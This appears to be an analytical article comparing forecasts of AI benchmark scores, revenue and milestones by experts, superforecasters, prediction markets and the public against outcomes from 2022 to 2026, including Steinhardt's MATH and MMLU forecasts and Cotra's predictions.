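Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but the AI results do not rule it out. On all four tests, anyone who expected faster progress than the superforecasters did would probably have scored better, whether they knew more about AI or were just more hopeful. Separating knowledge from optimism would require AI questions on which progress was disappointing, like the robustness benchmark in Steinhardt's contest. An expert who correctly predicted both fast progress on MATH and slow progress on robustness would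 clearly be drawing on knowledge rather than general optimism.

### Short-range accuracy and extinction risk

The groups disagreed most about the distant future. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

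The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so they do not show whether the superforecasters' lower estimates or the experts' higher ones were more accurate.

It was also a weak test of the long-term forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If two people make the same forecasts for 2024, the results for that year cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

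Some of the long-range forecasts were inconsistent with one another. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median for the same event by 2100 was lower, at 3%, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' medians were more inconsistent, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

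More questions resolve in 2030, and the groups differ sharply on some of them. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%.

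## Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023, and how forecasts have fared since

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt followed his own advice to other researchers and published forecasts for 30 June 2023, along with the reasoning behind them. He made the forecasts in July 2022 in a one-hour meeting with his research group, who listed considerations, looked up figures, wrote down first guesses, discussed them and revised them.

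### How Steinhardt forecast MATH

Steinhardt began with easy improvements to Minerva, which held the record of 50.3%. The most promising was a better way of choosing among its answers. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the 62-billion-parameter version reached the right answer by sound reasoning at least once on at least 68% of problems, but majority voting picked the right answer on only 43%. A better method might therefore gain up to 25 points, and Steinhardt found a gain of 8 easy to imagine.

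Steinhardt guessed that the possible improvements would add more than 20 points in total, including about 5 from more mathematical training text, 4 from better training of the underlying model, 3 to 5 from better prompting, and a couple from a larger model. But it was not certain that anyone would try them all. Assuming that a large organisation worked on the problem, his 25th percentile was a gain of 14 points (a score of 64%), his median 21 (71%) and his 80th percentile 28 (78%).

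He also extended the trend. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he took to be 2.9 points a month. Another year at that pace would bring it to 85%. (His dates actually give about 2.7 points a month, and 83%.) But on other benchmarks a big early jump had usually led to slower progress, so he assumed 60% of the previous pace:

50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 ≈ 71

The two methods agree, but this is only limited reassurance, because the assumption that progress would continue at 60% of its previous pace was a guess. Assuming 40% would have given an answer of 64%, and assuming 80% would have given 78%.

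Steinhardt also estimated the chance that nobody would make any progress. He counted six language models that had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−r), which is 18% for a rate of 1.7. For major papers aimed specifically at mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1, which gives 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. He settled on 12% because a slow year for one would probably be a slow year for the other, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH or use Minerva's methods.

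Given all this, and having guessed too low before, Steinhardt arrived at a median of 71%. He then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. His final forecast had a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%, a much wider range than the Hypermind forecasters had given for 2022.

### Why Hypermind's MMLU forecast looked too low

On MMLU, DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record with 67.5%. But Minerva did much better than Chinchilla in science and mathematics, scoring 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%, and those subjects make up 19 of the benchmark's 57. A model that matched Minerva in those subjects and Chinchilla in the rest would score

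67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

At the time, the Hypermind forecasters' median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. They expected a year of research to produce a lower score than combining the strengths of two existing models could.

The two models belonged to different companies, so somebody would have to train a new one, and Steinhardt gave this only a 65% chance. That is a possible defense of their forecast, but a median of 72.5% also left very little room for other improvements, and the record had risen by 7.5 points between December 2021 and March 2022 alone. A commenter on Steinhardt's forecasts pointed out that another model, Flan-PaLM, had reached 75.2%. It did so in October 2022, with eight months still to go.

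Steinhardt's own median was 82%, and he gave a one in four chance of a score above 89%.

### The 2023 results

In June 2023, the record on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the record on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. He had guessed slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU.

Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August 2022, a month longer than Steinhardt, and could have read his published criticism of their MMLU median. The MMLU result was still far outside their distribution, for the second year running. They did better on MATH. Although their median of 64.1% was further from the result than Steinhardt's, he judged that they had beaten both him and Metaculus because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result. A participant wondered whether the Hypermind figures included old forecasts that people had never updated.

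Steinhardt was mostly right about where progress would come from. OpenAI researchers had set the MATH record with a version of GPT-4. He attributed about 9 points of the gain to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, 2 to its having more training text, and 8 to further training on model-written step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer. He subtracted a point because the researchers had used less mathematical text than Google. These figures are all guesses, since OpenAI published few details about GPT-4. In his earlier list of causes, he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more text, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

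The OpenAI researchers also found a better way than majority voting to choose among answers, which was the improvement Steinhardt had thought most promising. It added about ten points, but the result didn't count because the researchers had trained on data that the rules prohibited. If it had counted, the record would have been close to 80%, roughly his 70th percentile, and his forecasts would have been a little low on both benchmarks.

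For MMLU, Steinhardt correctly expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at the test. He probably underestimated how much scale alone would help.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, with Metaculus slightly ahead, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking is based on only two questions, and he was ranking himself. He would also settle any dispute over the MATH result, an arrangement he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy". The XPT groups' places are the least certain, because he had judged them against the forecasts of Metaculus, which was itself being ranked. Hypermind's last place is more certain, at least for MMLU.

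The Metaculus forecasts from July 2022 also covered later years. The crowd's median forecasts for MATH were 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025, and those for MMLU were 88% and 93%. Most of the error on MATH disappeared once forecasters had seen Minerva. Hypermind's 2021 forecast for 2025 missed by more than 40 points, while the Metaculus forecast for the same date was at least six points too low.

### Metaculus had sometimes expected too much

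Before the Hypermind results, there was little reason to think that forecasters generally underestimated AI. In July 2021, an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress too soon. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, summarises that analysis and adds a larger test of his own, using 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023.

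For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's forecast where the result fell. If forecasters have no bias, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. They were for all the questions combined, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough that it could be due to chance.

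The overestimates were often large. When a forecast was too high, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. It seemed to Prieto that none of the biggest surprises came from a paper that appeared just before the deadline, as Minerva had.

Some of these questions had little to do with AI capabilities. One of the computing power questions was about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window depends partly on conference deadlines. So the overestimates are weak evidence that forecasters expected too much of AI itself, but they are evidence against the idea that forecasters are too cautious about everything related to AI.

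Although Metaculus placed high in Steinhardt's ranking, its forecasts in this tournament were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers, and worse than its average on other numerical questions. Accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters.

### The 2025 survey: good on benchmarks, poor on revenue

In late 2024, AI Digest, a publication that tracks AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part. Most were early in their careers. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this group should have been especially likely to overestimate progress.

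| Benchmark | Task | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering (expert solution = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Problems that take mathematicians hours or days | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

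The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. Forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew how hard AI companies were working on it. Their Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. The OSWorld forecast missed by nearly 13 points, though Epoch AI calls it fairly close.

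The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the record from 2% to 24%. Forecasters who answered after the announcement had already seen more than half of the year's progress, just as some XPT participants had seen Minerva's result before forecasting MATH. The final RE-Bench score is limited because it came from a single model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have done better.

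People who expected very advanced AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

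The survey caused part of the error. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 3.4 gives about $22 billion, so the outdated number explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating revenue growth.

They overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecaster thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. One event happening at 30% odds is not very surprising, but many forecasters had argued that AI would give non-experts little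 useful help.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, finished third in the survey. She entered her predictions on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, but still guessed too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue prediction was too low, at about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. Cotra noted that people are usually said to make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be in practice.

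In January 2026 she made ten predictions about what AI systems could do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%, so she expected about five successes. By 13 August she judged that AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it had probably managed another, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and thought it was close to making a coherent four-minute video.

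She thought AI had met one of the harder tasks "in spirit", writing a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided. AI had not planned a wedding for 100 guests, matched a top player at a complex new strategy game, made a festival-quality film, or created a long, high-quality text game.

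Three or four successes by mid-August is somewhat ahead of schedule, since five were expected by December. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with most of the surprise in mathematics. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which she thought also made them easier for AI. She had also forecast that by December AI could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was clearly too low.

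### Experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey that, like the XPT, allows comparisons between groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

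At the time of the first round in mid-2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. The median expert predicted that it would reach 31% by the end of the year, superforecasters predicted about the same, and the public predicted 27%. The actual year-end score was about 41%. All three medians were too low, but the experts' miss was modest, because the median expert had given a one in four chance of a score above 41.3%.

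Their longer forecasts did far worse. The experts expected 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 38% and 50%. By September 2026 the record was 94%, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That was already above the median expert's 75th percentile for 2030. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the rise may therefore come from better questions, but the forecasts were too far off for that to explain the whole gap.

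Another question covered the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This was a clear miss under the rules, but because they count the highest score, a lucky run on one small set can settle such a question permanently. A commenter pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. That result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true score from about 12% to 62%.

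In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. That already exceeded the public's median, and more than seven months remained for AI to exceed the other two. The superforecasters' median was slightly higher than the experts', unlike in the XPT.

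Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these famous open problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind.

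This running tally makes forecasters look worse than a final one might. A record score in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030. For example, the experts predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. If that is far too optimistic, it will take years to find out. The FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 avoids this problem because its date has passed, and the experts' error on it was much smaller.

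Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events have also moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, at about 70% to 90% of its pace. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.
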